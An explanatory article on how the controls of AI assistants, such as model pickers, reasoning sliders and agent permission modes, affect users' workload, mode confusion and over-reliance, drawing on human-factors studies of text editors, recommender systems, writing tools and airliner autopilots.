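# How the design of controls in AI assistants affects workload, mode confusion and over-reliance

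## What do controls, modes, workload and over-reliance mean in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks as well. Its controls are the menus, switches, sliders and approval buttons that change what it does, and their number is growing. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long studied how controls affect operators, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Much of that work concerns workload (the mental effort a task demands), mode confusion (not knowing, or being wrong about, what state the system is in or what it will do there) and over-reliance (accepting an output or action that is wrong or unwanted), all of which can also arise in a chat window.

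### The controls in one session

Someone on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan wants to turn a folder of sales figures into a slide deck. The desktop app has a menu with two entries, ChatGPT and Codex. Codex is for software development, while ChatGPT has a toggle between Chat, for quick questions, and Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes Work as an agent for longer jobs. An agent is an assistant that carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions.

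The user starts in Chat, where a model picker offers GPT-6 or the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Thinking slider runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every GPT-6 setting up to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra powers Pro, so the slider, which appears to control only effort, can also change the model. Switching to Work brings up a second model picker with a different list of models, a choice of speeds, and its own reasoning levels, some of which are hidden until the user selects them in Settings.

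Now the agent needs material. The user opens a local folder to it and connects an email account through a plugin, a link to an outside app. Plugins have a permission setting of their own, by default "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain the default with health records: ChatGPT may read the connected data without asking each time, but it stops for permission before emailing a training plan to the user's running partner. That stop is an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. (A user who is talking to Work by voice on a phone still has to approve on the screen.)

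Other controls are in the settings. Memory carries facts from one conversation to the next. A personality menu offers Default and six alternatives, including Professional and Cynical. OpenAI says the choice changes style but not abilities and applies to every chat, including existing ones. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes finer adjustments, such as more or less warmth.

Coding agents add a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need the user's approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the modes range from Manual, where the agent asks before most edits and commands, to a bypass mode that skips nearly all checks. Codex has a comparable option, "Approve for me", which passes eligible requests to a separate automatic reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*.

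It helps to sort all this by what each control changes.

| What changes | Controls |
|---|---|
| The answer | Model picker, thinking or reasoning level, personality |
| The system's freedom to act | Chat, Work or Codex; permission mode; approval prompts |
| What the system knows | Memory, access to files and connected data |

Some controls fit more than one category. An email plugin gives the assistant more information when it reads the inbox and lets it do more when it sends a message, and moving from Chat to Work changes both the list of models and the assistant's freedom to act. Choosing among these products takes enough thought that one university wrote instructions for it. BYU-Idaho's *Chat, Work, and Codex* (2026) advises anyone unsure to stay in the browser or the phone app, where Codex, the most expensive tool, doesn't appear and can't be opened by accident.

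### Modes, and why attention matters to them

Product menus use the word "mode" loosely, but Larry Tesler, who designed text editors at Xerox and later worked on Apple's Lisa computer, gave it a strict meaning in 1981. He restates it in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* (2012): a mode is a state of the interface that lasts for some time, belongs to no particular object, and has no role except "to place an interpretation on operator input". Caps Lock is a clear example. Some old text editors also had modes, so that a letter key typed a letter in one state and issued a command in another. Tesler says the results were sometimes disastrous when the user had the wrong state in mind.

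Assistants fit this definition badly. ChatGPT lets a user confine a project's memory to that project, and this setting belongs to an object. A permission mode affects how the agent interprets what the user types, but it also governs what the agent does over the next hour while the user types nothing. It works better here to define a mode more loosely, as a system state in which the same user input has a different effect than it would in another state. Someone who types "fix the login page" into Claude Code gets a written proposal in plan mode and changed files in the mode that accepts edits.

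Jef Raskin, who began Apple's Macintosh project, included the user's attention in his definition of a mode. In his wording, which DePaul University's *Modes* reproduces for students, an interface is modal "with respect to a given gesture" if two conditions hold. The system must have several possible responses to the gesture, depending on the system's current state, and that state must not be the user's "locus of attention", meaning what the user is attending to at that moment. If the user is aware of the state, the interface is not modal, even if its menus call the state a mode.

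Under Raskin's definition, the Thinking slider is not modal in the seconds after the user moves it, but may become modal twenty minutes later, even though the software hasn't changed. Nobody can count such modes from a screenshot, so the definition is awkward as a design specification. But it does predict where errors will happen, and it explains why an indicator on the screen may not prevent them. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, gives the example of a text editor whose mode indicator is at the bottom of the screen while the writer is looking at the insertion point. After a few seconds' distraction, the writer starts typing in the wrong mode, which van Rossum reports having done many times. Tesler, a critic of modes, accepts that they can be good when they support a familiar metaphor, such as picking up a brush, and the current mode is shown where the user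 is almost certain to be looking.

For AI assistants, it seems clearest to use "mode" for the state of the system, whether or not the user has noticed it, and separate terms for the user's confusion and errors. Mode confusion, which has contributed to aircraft accidents, is a mistaken or missing belief about which mode is active. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode.

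Such an error could happen in Claude Code. Pressing Shift+Tab switches the session to the next permission mode, so a user can press it to leave plan mode. But if the agent has just finished its plan and is showing the approval prompt, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. Anthropic tells users to press Esc first. A user who has enabled both bypass mode and auto mode also passes through bypass on the way to auto, so stopping one press early leaves the session with almost no checks.

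A mode can also change without the user directly commanding it, which is called an indirect mode change. For example, when someone on the $200 plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 at Medium. OpenAI also warns that a change to a project's memory setting may take a few hours to work, and until then the menu may not match what the system is doing. The documentation does not always settle which state is active. OpenAI's release notes for October 7, 2026 list GPT-6 Luna as the model for free users, while its help page on models lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

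Mode errors are also harder to notice in an AI assistant than in a text editor, which probably makes them worse. Typing in the wrong editor mode immediately produces visible garbage, but an answer from a weaker model, or from the right model at low effort, reads much like any other answer, so the user may never discover the mistake.

### Workload and how researchers measure it

Workload can't be seen on a screen, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people how demanding a task was. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the computerised version, the person marks a point on a line for each scale, and the program stores it as a number from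 0 to 100. A high number for performance means the person thinks the task went badly.

The person then weights the six scales by going through all 15 pairs and picking the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of this task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

Suppose someone has just checked an agent's edits to a long spreadsheet. The ratings are 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 40 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration, and the weights in the same order are 5, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 2. The score is then

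(350 + 0 + 80 + 90 + 180 + 100) / 15 ≈ 53.

A plain average of the six ratings gives 43. The difference from the weighted score matters because many researchers leave the weighting out. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls this the most common modification of the procedure and argues that such changes make published results hard to compare.

Opinions of the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) differ. NASA calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. Hart (2006), one of its inventors, surveyed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* and judged it easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences experimenters care about. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, rates it at 38% on a checklist of good practice in building scales. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) defends the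 questionnaire's influence but mentions that some scholars suspect its use has become an academic tradition.

The more basic problem is that the scores are self-reported. A score records how hard the work felt to one person, and according to NASA's own manual, people differ in what they mean by workload. The weights are partly meant to correct for this. People also normally give their ratings after the task. NASA's researchers found that ratings made afterwards agreed closely with ratings made during a simulation, but their raters had a visual replay to help them remember. A user looking back on an hour with an agent, with fifty-seven dull minutes and three alarming ones, has to give one set of ratings for the whole hour.

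No scale separates the effort of a task from the effort of working the assistant's controls, so a researcher who wants to measure how much effort a control adds has to compare the same task with and without it. A low workload score is also ambiguous, because someone who clicks "yes" to every proposed edit will report much less mental demand than someone who reads each one.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as error rates

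To measure over-reliance, a researcher needs to know which of the outputs shown to a person were wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejected. For an agent's actions, "wrong" has to include "unwanted", because an agent can delete a file without error even though the user would never have asked it to.

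The two rates have different denominators, so they can move independently, and a change that improves one often harms the other. Imagine a user who sees 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without a warning and then with a banner telling users to check for mistakes. (The figures are invented.)

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 30% |
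| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 84 | 78 |

The warning halves over-reliance but increases the user's total mistakes, because it stops the user from accepting 6 wrong answers and leads them to reject 12 right ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for drug doses but probably not for restaurant tips.

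Whether the warning is worth having also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If half the answers were wrong and the user kept the same four rates, the warning would raise correct decisions from 67.5 to 75 per hundred. At these rates, the warning breaks even when a third of the answers are wrong. If only one in twenty is wrong, accepting a wrong answer has to do 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one before the warning is worth having. So a warning that made sense for a weak model can become a nuisance on a better one, even if people respond to it in the same way.

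Here, the banner made the user more suspicious of every answer. A control that helped the user tell right answers from wrong ones could lower both over-reliance and under-reliance. Designers therefore need studies to report both rates, not just over-reliance.

Usage logs rarely yield either rate, because nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. For example, OpenAI reports that more than 70% of users of ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected data without asking each time. This figure measures which setting people prefer, not how many of them allowed something they should have stopped.

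Trust is an attitude, the belief or feeling that the system will do well, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is a behaviour, accepting the output or letting the action run. The two often go together, but not always, so reliance is an imperfect measure of trust. A programmer with a deadline may approve a change from an agent they distrust, and an accountant who thinks highly of the assistant may recheck every total because the firm requires it. A trust questionnaire can miss automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own checking, because this bias shows up in what people do.

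Workload, mode confusion and over-reliance are worth studying together because a control that lowers one can raise another. Anthropic, for example, presents Claude Code's permission modes as a trade-off between convenience and oversight. Manual mode repeatedly interrupts the user, which takes effort and may cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Auto mode passes the review to a second model, so the user gets fewer interruptions but also fewer chances to stop an unwanted action, and Anthropic says the mode "does not guarantee safety". The user also has to keep track of which mode is on, which is harder because some command prompts include an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to auto mode. An experimenter who measured only workload would probably prefer auto mode, without learning which unwanted actions it had allowed.

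## Do more controls make a system harder to use?

The evidence is mixed on whether more controls make a system harder to use. Each new control should add some difficulty, because it gives the user something else to read, understand and decide about. But practised users choose almost as fast from a long menu as from a short one. Extra options put shoppers off in some experiments and not in others. One research group found that workload rose steeply as it added controls to a music recommender, but a year later, with a different design, it found no such rise.

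### What Hick's law covers

The best-known formula on the subject is Hick's law, which the British psychologist William Edmund Hick published in 1952. It gives the time a person takes to respond when one of n equally likely signals appears:

T = a + b log2(n + 1)

Here *a* is the time for everything except choosing, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of *n* + 1. The 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about whether a signal will come.

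Plausible values for a practised person are a = 0.2 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds. With these values, choosing from a menu of 3 options takes 0.50 seconds, because log2(4) is 2. Choosing from 12 options takes about 0.76 seconds, because log2(13) is about 3.7. Quadrupling the menu therefore adds about a quarter of a second. The formula also implies that submenus slow the user down. If a designer splits the 12 options into three groups of four, the user makes one choice of 0.50 seconds and another of 0.55, for a total of about 1.05 seconds.

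Hick's law has no term for the time it takes to work out which option is right. Hick's participants knew every option in advance and pressed the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. Someone choosing between High and Extra High reasoning for a tax question can find both labels at a glance, but takes longer to work out whether the question needs the extra effort.

Hick's law doesn't describe newcomers either, because they have to read an unfamiliar menu before they can choose from it, and reading time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries. *A Predictive Model of Menu Performance* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg, 2007) combines the two patterns. Users search slowly down the list at first, then move towards Hick's curve as they learn where things are. If a vendor keeps renaming and rearranging its menu, users have to go back to the slow search.

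### Too many options and too many features

A separate literature covers choices that people must think about. It began with *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000), in which grocery shoppers passed a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped at it bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

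Choice overload has been hard to reproduce reliably. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, with large differences between experiments. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, used 99 results from 7,202 participants to examine what might explain those differences. They concluded that overload appears when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult for another reason such as time pressure, when people don't know what they want, and when they are trying to choose something rather than just browsing.

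These two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to, because a real effect that occurs under some conditions and disappears or reverses under others could average out near zero. The list of conditions is what's useful to a designer, and a model picker seems to meet several of them. The names are hard to compare, and many users have no settled preference between two models they can't tell apart. But a user can leave a picker on its default, while a shopper who wants jam has to choose a jar. The experiments also mostly measured purchases and satisfaction rather than how hard people had to think, so they are only indirect evidence about workload.

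Shoppers are also done choosing once they buy a jam, whereas people use a product's controls for months. In *Feature Fatigue*, Thompson, Hamilton and Rust (2005) asked people to evaluate electronic products, including digital video players with 7 or 21 features, before and after using them. Before use, people leaned towards the products with more features, even though they realised these would be harder to operate. After use, ease of operation mattered more to them, and their preference for more features shrank or reversed. A vendor that decides which controls to add by surveying people who haven't used them yet will probably add too many.

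### Adding controls to a music recommender

The closest direct test of this question is a study of song recommendations. Jin, Cardoso and Verbert (2017), in *How Do Different Levels of User Control Affect Cognitive Load*, built a recommender on top of Spotify and recruited 90 Spotify users online. Each participant did three tasks, in mixed order. In one, they could only sort the list of recommended songs. In another, they could also choose the artists, tracks or genres that the recommendations drew on. In the third, they could also use sliders and ranked lists to change how much weight the algorithm gave each of those sources. After each task, they rated 20 songs from 1 to 5 and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

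The researchers ran the whole thing with three recommendation algorithms, giving 30 people to each.

| Algorithm | Measure | Sorting | Sorting and sources | Sorting, sources and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the user's top artists, tracks and genres | Workload | 31.4 | 46.1 | 57.1 |
| | Song rating | 2.08 | 2.95 | 3.49 |
| Based on followed artists | Workload | 30.2 | 38.6 | 50.3 |
| | Song rating | 2.41 | 2.92 | 3.54 |
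| Mixture of both | Workload | 34.4 | 45.9 | 52.1 |
| | Song rating | 2.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 |

Workload rose at every step, by 18 to 26 points in total. Song ratings also rose, but with the mixed algorithm the last step added 6 points of workload and barely improved the ratings.

The top row does not isolate the effect of extra controls, because Jin and colleagues told participants which controls to use. People using the fullest version had three tasks and people using the simplest had one, so the fullest version would have taken more work even if every control were trivial. The scores therefore reflect the length of the task as well as the number of controls. They also reflect the kind of control, because the researchers added controls in a fixed order of difficulty, and reweighting an algorithm is more abstract than sorting a list. By contrast, people can leave ChatGPT's personality menu unopened,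 and then the only effort it could add is that of ignoring it.

In the click logs for the version with the most controls, more than half of all interactions were with the sorting and rating controls, and only 12% to 21% were with the weights. Nearly all the participants who liked adjusting the weights had experience with recommender systems.

A year later, two members of the team ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Effects of Personal Characteristics on Music Recommender Systems* (Jin, Tintarev and Verbert, 2018). It again used three controls, one each for the recommended list, the source data and the algorithm's weights. This time all eight combinations were tested, from no controls to all three, with 30 different people in each. Everyone had to spend at least ten minutes making a playlist for an occasion such as a dance party, but nobody had to work through a list of controls.

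With the task held constant, workload no longer rose with each added control. People with no controls reported the lowest workload, and adding either the source control or the weights control alone increased it. But two or three controls did not produce significantly more workload than one. People with both the source and weights controls reported less workload than people with just one of them. They also accepted more of the songs, and acceptance was highest with all three controls.

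A plausible explanation for the odd result about pairs is that an incomplete set of controls can be harder to use than a complete one. For example, a slider that gives more weight to an artist is frustrating if the artist is wrong and you can't replace them. If so, the effort depends on whether the controls let people finish what they're trying to do, not on how many there are.

The 2018 experiment by Jin and colleagues had only 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate rise in workload. The researchers also kept the screen identical in every condition by greying out the controls that didn't work, so people with no working controls still saw all of them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about controls people can use, but it can't measure the effect of clutter, which may be the bigger worry for a chat assistant with a dozen rarely used switches.

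An earlier experiment suggests why some control might help. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) had 267 Facebook users try a system that recommended bands based on what their friends liked. Some could adjust the weight of each band they had liked, some the weight of each friend, and some nothing. Those with a control said they understood the system better. Users who understood it better tended to feel more in control, and those who felt more in control tended to think better of the recommendations and be more satisfied with the system. Users with a control also spent less time inspecting the results, by 11 seconds with the band weights and 23 seconds with the friend weights.

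Control mostly improved how people felt about the system. Average song ratings were 3.27 without control, slightly higher with control over friends (3.38) and slightly lower with control over bands (3.15). Knijnenburg and colleagues didn't measure workload, and they compared no control with one control, so their study offers little evidence about going from five controls to ten.

### Sliders compared with typed requests

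In a chat assistant, the alternative to a control is usually typing, rather than having no control, as in the comparisons so far. The text box can already do most of what a tone slider does, and in a sense it offers more options than any other control, but none of them are visible. The user has to think of "less formal" before asking for it. Interface designers call this the difference between recall and recognition. It is generally easier to pick out an option when you see it than to come up with it unaided.

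Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, tested this with sliders generated for each writing request. A language model writes 30 versions of the text, and the system records the model's internal activity for each one. The system then finds the directions in which the versions differ most, and a second model names each direction. The sliders were Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance for a paragraph about a thunderstorm, and Urgency, Formality and Directness for an urgent message to colleagues. When the user moves a slider, the system pushes the model's internal activity in that direction as it rewrites the text.

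Sixteen people revised five drafts with the sliders and the same five by typing instructions. Half used the sliders first. The participants rated the work on seven-point scales.

| | Typing | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median) | 6 | 6 |
| Minutes per task (mean) | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Changes per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

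All 16 participants rated mental demand lower with the sliders. They made slightly more changes in a little over half as much time, so each change must have taken less effort. When asked directly, 14 said the sliders took less effort.

But only 9 of the 16 participants felt more in control with the sliders, which is no different from chance, and the group split evenly on which interface they would want for their own writing. Those who preferred typing liked being able to say exactly what they wanted. Making the task easier evidently didn't reliably make people feel more in control. A person can find the sliders easy because there isn't much to do with them.

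That also raises a doubt about the workload figures. Mallavarapu and Gu told people in the slider condition to rely on the sliders, although the full system also accepts typed edits. With at most three ready-made dimensions and a box for adding more, people will want fewer changes, so they will finish sooner and feel less strain. Participants judged their own success, and nobody else graded the texts. The experiment shows that the sliders were easier to work with, but not whether the writing was as good.

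The evidence on recall is stronger. Before seeing the sliders, participants wrote down what they meant to change. Afterwards, all 16 agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes. One participant said of the Dissonance slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". The sliders probably both bring out wishes that users already had and create new ones, and the difference may not matter much for workload.

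It is also unclear whether DimSteer's elaborate method for finding sliders made the difference. Mallavarapu and Gu showed eight other people only the slider names, alongside names that GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested for the same request. The participants judged individual names from the two sources useful about equally often (81% and 84%). They preferred DimSteer's sets as a whole in 21 of 32 comparisons, and more often called its names both useful and unexpected. Still, much of the benefit may come from seeing sensible options, however they are generated.

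In Malleable Prompting, the user types a request first, and the system then turns phrases in it into controls. Given "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", it makes a slider for "funny" and a counter for the paragraphs. These controls allow finer adjustment, but users still have to recall what to ask for, because they type the request themselves. At each step of writing, the system compares how likely the model is to produce a given word with and without "funny" in the request, and multiplies the difference by the slider's value, from 0 to 3. At 0 the phrase has no influence, at 1 it has its normal influence, and above 1 the system exaggerates its influence.

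*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports a test comparing sliders with typed numbers, such as "formality: 2/7". With perfect control, raising the setting one step on the seven-step scale would make the text one step more formal. On average, the text moved 0.61 of a step with sliders and 0.32 with typed numbers, as judged by another language model that agreed only moderately with human raters. Typed adjustment may be tiring partly because the model responds weakly to it, so the user has to ask again.

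Twelve people who use AI for writing every day then tried to reproduce set texts with each method. With Malleable Prompting they created 346 controls, about 29 each, in a task capped at 15 minutes. The users had made or accepted these controls from their own words, for the text in front of them, which may be why the large number didn't seem to be a problem. The follow-up questionnaire asked about their experience in general and didn't use the NASA-TLX scales, so there is no workload score to compare with DimSteer's.

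With Dynamic Prompt Middleware, the model generates controls based on the user's request. Drosos, Williams and colleagues (2025) built it for people who want something explained, such as a spreadsheet formula or a piece of code, and compared it with a fixed list of generally useful options. The 16 participants preferred the tailored controls, which gave them more control and made it easier to supply context, but they had trouble predicting how the controls would affect the answer. Controls that change with every request are more relevant, but users can't learn them as they would a fixed list, so in Hick's terms choosing among them stays slow.

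PromptCanvas, a writing workspace where users assemble their own set of generated controls, showed a more modest reduction in workload than DimSteer. In *Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (2025), mental demand averaged 1.89 with the workspace and 3.06 with a static interface, while frustration averaged 1.28 and 2.17. The other workload scales did not differ significantly. 56% of participants said the workspace took less effort than a chat interface, compared with 14 out of 16 for DimSteer.

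A structured interface can also add work. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of doing creative work with a model in an experiment with nearly 500 people. In some modes, the person led and the model offered questions or suggestions; these were compared with a mode in which the model led and with an ordinary chatbot. Workload was highest in the human-led modes. The gap was large against the model-led mode (0.78 to 0.86 standard deviations) and smaller against the ordinary chatbot (0.37 to 0.45). People who reported a higher workload also felt slightly more ownership of the result, but workload explained only 3% of the variation in ownership.

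*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system that asks users multiple-choice questions and writes the prompt for them. Its four users reported much lower workload than when they wrote prompts themselves. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size, but recordings of brain activity suggest that writing prompts produced peaks of effort with idle waiting in between, while answering questions kept effort moderate and steady. Questions can save effort by replacing prompt writing, but they add effort when they hand the creative work back to the user, so a menu that labels both kinds "guided mode" would hide the difference.

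### When the reply is the hard part

Users have to read the answer as well as ask for it, so a control that makes asking easier doesn't help much if the answer is hard to read.

In *Precision Proactivity* (2025), Lepine, Kim and colleagues gave 34 finance professionals up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer with the help of GPT-4o. Prompts averaged 34 words and replies averaged 404. The researchers broke the job into 101 subtasks, marked where each came up in the transcripts, and had experienced valuers grade the finished reports.

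They then estimated two kinds of cognitive load, meaning demands on a person's working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subtask. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented, and they scored it as high when a reply didn't address what the user had raised or brought in unrelated material. An increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a report section scoring about half a point lower on a scale of 0 to 5. The same increase in intrinsic load was associated with a drop of 0.15 points. The link with extraneous load was strong among the less experienced half of the group and too weak to be reliable among the rest.

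Lepine and colleagues inferred load from the text and did not ask participants how hard they found anything, so "load" here measures how incoherent the conversation was. They also didn't assign anyone to good or bad replies, so the study doesn't establish that long, disordered replies overload people. A person who is already lost may write muddled prompts, get muddled replies and hand in a poor report. There is some sign of this in the data, where disordered prompts tended to precede disordered replies, while the reverse link was close to zero.

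Among the signs of disorder, task switching was the most clearly associated with poor work. Task switching means that the conversation moves to a different subtask, for example because the model brings up one the user didn't ask about. Once the researchers had accounted for switching, replies that only wandered into loosely related ideas no longer predicted worse work. They did not measure length itself.

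In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analysed more than 84,000 everyday conversations about money and health, nearly all with ChatGPT and the rest with Gemini. They looked for two signs of trouble: users repeating an earlier request in similar words, and users saying that they didn't understand the reply. Longer replies did not consistently go with more of either, which is further evidence against a simple rule about length. When replies were short, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as replies got longer. In the finance conversations, requests for complex research had about twice the odds of a repeated prompt, regardless of how the replies were written.

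Repeating a request is a rough sign of mental effort, because people also do it when the answer was wrong or they want another version, and those who struggle in silence leave no record of it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer dialogue and more information raised cognitive load. A setting for shorter answers would therefore probably help some people with some tasks, but it would do little for someone whose assistant keeps changing the subject.

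### Number, relevance or recall

In most of these experiments, the conditions differed in more than the number of controls.

| Study | What differed | What seems to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2017 | Controls people had to use | Number, mixed with length and difficulty of the task |
| Jin and colleagues, 2018 | Controls people could use for the same task | Relevance: whether the controls work together |
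| Knijnenburg and colleagues | No control or one | Relevance: a control that shows how the system works |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Typing or sliders | Recall, perhaps helped by a narrower task |
| *From Words to Widgets* | Typing or controls made from typed words | Precision, since users had already recalled what they wanted |
| Drosos and colleagues | Fixed or tailored controls | Relevance, at some cost in predictability |
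| Lepine and colleagues | How well replies kept to the user's subtask | Relevance of the reply |

Of the possible causes of difficulty, the number of controls by itself has the weakest support. It matters when people must work through every control or read an unfamiliar menu. The relevance of the controls has the broadest support. The evidence that having to recall controls makes a system harder to use comes mainly from one small experiment, but the effect was large and fits designers' long-held belief that recognizing an option is easier than recalling it.

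None of these experiments varied only the number of unneeded controls on the screen while keeping the person, the assistant and the task the same. Until one does, the best guess is that designers should worry less about how many positions ChatGPT's Thinking slider has than about how they are labeled. A label like "Extra High" doesn't show what that position would do for the question someone has just typed. If people could see that for each of the five positions, few would have trouble choosing.

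## How do pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

Pilots mostly lose track of an autopilot when they are busy and it either changes mode without a direct command or responds to a command in a way they didn't expect. A clear label helps someone choose a setting, but helps less if the setting then changes by itself. Airliners have had controls that do this since the 1980s, and the evidence about them comes from pilot surveys, simulator experiments and accident inquiries.

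### How a flight management system changes modes

A flight management system is a set of linked computers that can fly an airliner along a planned route, from shortly after takeoff through landing. Pilots enter the route, and the speeds and altitudes they want along it, on a keyboard with a small screen. They can also dial in a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, on a panel below the windscreen and engage a mode to reach it. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers. Abbreviations on the display in front of each pilot show which modes are active.

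The modes differ in what controls the speed, as well as in their targets. In some modes the autothrottle holds the speed by changing thrust, and in others the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose while thrust stays fixed. A pilot who is wrong about the mode may therefore also be wrong about whether anything is controlling the speed.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe three ways an autopilot's mode can change. The simplest is for the pilot to press a button. The mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the selected altitude. The system then switches to a mode that holds that altitude, and the pilot has to engage a climb mode again to go higher. Finally, the system can change modes to protect the aircraft. On a Boeing 737-300, if the pilot selects a climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed,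 the system switches from vertical speed mode to one that keeps the speed safe. The rate of climb can then change sharply without any action by the pilot.

The second and third are indirect mode changes. A pilot can also cause one by accident, because an input can have an extra effect in certain conditions. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Normally, dialling in a lower altitude did nothing until the pilot pulled the knob. But this aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, where dialling in a lower one was enough to engage a descent mode that idles the engines. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to recover.

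Autopilot modes are harder to follow than those of the text editors in which researchers first studied mode errors. An editor changes mode only when the user presses something, so anyone who remembers their last few keystrokes can work out the mode. An autopilot can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a set limit, so the pilot needs to know the aircraft's altitude and speed, and what the software does at each limit. Feedback can be slow, because a speed the pilot enters during the cruise may have no visible effect until the descent begins. A pilot can also make a mode error without touching the controls, which a typist can't do, by letting the aircraft follow a mode the pilot doesn't know is active.

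Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said there were modes and features they didn't understand. The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot hadn't commanded, most often the protective switch out of vertical speed mode. Because 85% of the pilots didn't reply, the survey can't show how common such surprises are. Pilots also couldn't report gaps in their knowledge that they hadn't noticed.

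### What pilots missed on a simulated flight

Sarter and Woods looked for those gaps by having 20 airline pilots, one at a time, fly a 737-300 training simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours with such automation. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the co-pilot and the air traffic controller. The 60-minute flight mixed routine tasks with questions and failures that the researchers had chosen to probe known weak spots.

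Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven harder tests.

| Test | Result, of 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
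| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is locked on to the runway's signals | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back to stop the aircraft but leaves the autothrottle connected, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle when they answered the takeoff question. Three of them realised their mistake when asked directly about the autothrottle, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. One of the four who got it right was following what he took to be standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

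In another test, the researchers cut the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display.

Sarter and Woods identify three causes. The first is weak feedback. Pilots had to piece together the available information from several displays and screen pages, and sometimes the only sign of a problem was a missing symbol. The second is that pilots' mental models, or understanding of how the system works, had gaps or errors. Some pilots could explain the autothrottle's behaviour when asked, but didn't apply this knowledge to the aborted takeoff. The third is that the automation adds work when pilots are busiest. It helps most during the cruise, when there is little to do, and needs the most attention during climb and descent. The human-factors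 researcher Earl Wiener called this "clumsy automation".

The first two causes make each other worse. A pilot who gets little feedback has few chances to discover a mistaken belief. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can also avoid the problem for years by sticking to a few familiar methods.

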